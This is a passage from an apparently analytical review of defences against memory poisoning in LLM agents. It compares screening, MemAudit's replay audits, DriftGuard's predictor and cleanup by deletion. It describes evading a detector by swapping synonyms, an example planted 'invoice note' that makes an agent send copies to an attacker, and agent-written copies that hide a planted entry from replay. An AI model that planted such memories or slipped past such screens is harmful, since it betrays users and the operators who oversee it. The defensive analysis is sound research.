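An attacker who knew the detector's settings could evade it by replacing about four or five words per entry with synonyms. Between 80% and 100% of the entries got through, with no loss of retrieval. Gowda attributes this to the difference between swapping whole words and gradually changing an embedding. But Gowda also estimates that five swaps change the score by at most about 0.02, so the entries that escaped must have been very close to the cut-off or already below it. The gap between the two cut-offs may therefore matter more than the synonyms.

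The screen takes about two milliseconds per entry, so it could be an extra check that adds little delay. Gowda also combined other defences into one that caught every planted entry with no false alarms. The combined defence relies heavily on a hidden mark that the software adds to legitimate entries, and this mark does not protect an agent that stores the attacker's text automatically.

### Replaying a task without one entry

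Screening judges an entry by its text, but an operator can also test what the entry does. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, describe a method for use after someone has noticed harmful behaviour. They run the task again without one of the retrieved entries and see whether the harm disappears. The influence of an entry *m* is

$$I(m)=h(\text{all entries})-h(\text{all entries except }m)$$

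where *h* is 1 if the result is harmful and 0 if it is not. An entry with an influence of 1 was necessary for the harm.

This works better for split attacks than for repeated ones. If an attack needs three parts, removing any of them stops it, and all three have an influence of 1. If two planted entries each contain the whole false claim, removing either changes nothing, and both score 0. Gao and colleagues measured the difference for pairs of entries by comparing separate and joint removal:

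$$\Omega=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-\Delta_{ij}$$

Each Δ measures how much less closely the answer matches the attacker's aim after removal. Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when the attack needs both entries, and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when either one is enough. For the benchmark's split attacks, Ω averaged 0.176 and removing both entries had an effect of 0.478. Removing one entry therefore had an average effect of (0.478 + 0.176)/2 = 0.327, about two thirds of the effect of removing both.

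MemAudit adds a second score, which is high for entries that contradict similar entries in the store. It weights the replay score by 0.6 and the contradiction score by 0.4, then removes the entries with the highest totals. Tan and colleagues tested it on two of MINJA's agents. The last four columns show how often the attack succeeded.

| Agent and model | Planted share of store | Before removal | Replay only | Contradiction only | Both |
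|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, GPT-4o | 20% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Exam, GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Exam, DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 15% | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek-V3 | 15% | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

The paper reports DeepSeek's 10% as 0% in another table. The replay weight also affects the result. For the exam agent with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 34% of the time at a weight of 0.4 and 29% at 0.8. An operator could try several weights and replay the harmful task after each removal, but would not know in advance which weight to use.

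The method fails when planted entries make up about a quarter of the store. After removal, the attack on the exam agent still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time when 25% of entries had been planted, and the attack on the shopping agent succeeded 80% to 87% of the time at 24%. Tan and colleagues suggest that planted entries then support one another, so both scores fail. This is a serious limit against MINJA, because its original test on the exam agent left a store in which at least a quarter of the entries were planted.

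Tan and colleagues don't report how many of the removed entries were genuine. On the exam agent, an attack counts as successful whenever the answer to an attacked question is wrong, so a rate of 0% means that enough useful memories survived to answer those questions, but it doesn't measure performance on other questions. They also don't report how much compute the method needs, but every harmful task needs one replay for each entry the agent retrieved. The operator also has to know what the agent retrieved and notice the harm, which might never happen with the invoice note.

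### Predicting the result of a replay

Replaying a task before every action would be too slow for an agent in use. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the replays in advance and trains a model to predict their results. At each step of a training task, a language model rewrites one retrieved memory to remove anything suspicious, and the agent completes the task with each version. The researchers record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or made a failed task succeed. They do this three times per memory and take the majority result, so retrieving four memories means 12 altered replays per step.

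The predictor, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, uses only information available before the agent acts. It estimates the probability of each of the four effects and flags a memory if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrites the flagged memory before the agent reads it.

Pan and colleagues report how many harmful memories the predictor catches when it also flags 10% of the memories that are not harmful. The table converts their results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna into counts per 1,000 retrieved memories.

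| Test data | Harmful memories | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 64 | 43 | 21 | 94 |
| AgentPoison | 106 | 77 | 29 | 89 |
| MPBench | 41 | 23 | 18 | 96 |

On MPBench, about four in five flags would be false alarms. The predictor still did better than Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, the strongest language model in the comparison, catching 55% of the harmful memories rather than 40%. False alarms also do less damage than they would in a system that deletes flagged memories, because this one rewrites them and is meant to keep the useful part.

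In tests on working agents, the defence reduced attack success from 20–77% to 3–6%, depending on the attack and benchmark. The agents also completed more of their tasks, and the largest improvement was against dormant planted memories, where task success rose from 11.5% to 56.1%. Because these agents were under attack, the results don't show how much rewriting memories would harm an agent that wasn't. Task success collapsed when the threshold was so low that the system rewrote nearly every memory. The thresholds that worked best were between 0.033 and 0.093. The researchers chose them using labelled replays from each benchmark, and an operator would also need labelled replays to choose a threshold.

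DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens per task. A-MemGuard, an earlier memory defence, added 6.19 seconds, and a language model that inspected each retrieved memory added 8.53 seconds. Running the replays live would have taken about 20 times as long as DriftGuard. Because the training replays change one memory at a time, as MemAudit's do, the predictor can't learn that two memories are harmful when either alone would cause the harm. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture interactions between memories.

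### What deletion leaves behind

Deletion works well when the operator knows exactly what to delete. Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from the store, ran the search again and repeated the tasks in which the agent had given the attacker's answer. This time the agent gave the correct answer in 96.4% of direct cases, 90.5% of split cases and 93.1% of conditional cases. But the researchers had recorded which stored entries came from each planted text, and they didn't test copies the agent wrote during later tasks.

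Deleting the invoice note, for example, would leave the agent's own records of sending copies to the attacker. These records also make the note harder to find by replay. Once they are enough to cause the same behaviour, replaying without the note does not change what the agent does, so the note's measured influence is zero.

An operator could trace copies of a planted entry if the software recorded which entries the agent had retrieved whenever it wrote a new one. Deleting everything connected to the planted entry would remove the copies but also many genuine memories. If 10% of the store is already connected to it and each session retrieves five entries at random, a session has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of retrieving at least one connected entry. Everything written in such a session would then count as connected too. It might be better to replay tasks without any of the connected entries,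 then restore them a few at a time while checking whether the harm returns.

For heavily poisoned stores, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory. This removes every later copy in the store without having to trace them, but the operator has to know when the attack began and loses every genuine memory written since. Files that the agent changed outside the store, such as code containing a planted rule, would still have to be repaired separately.
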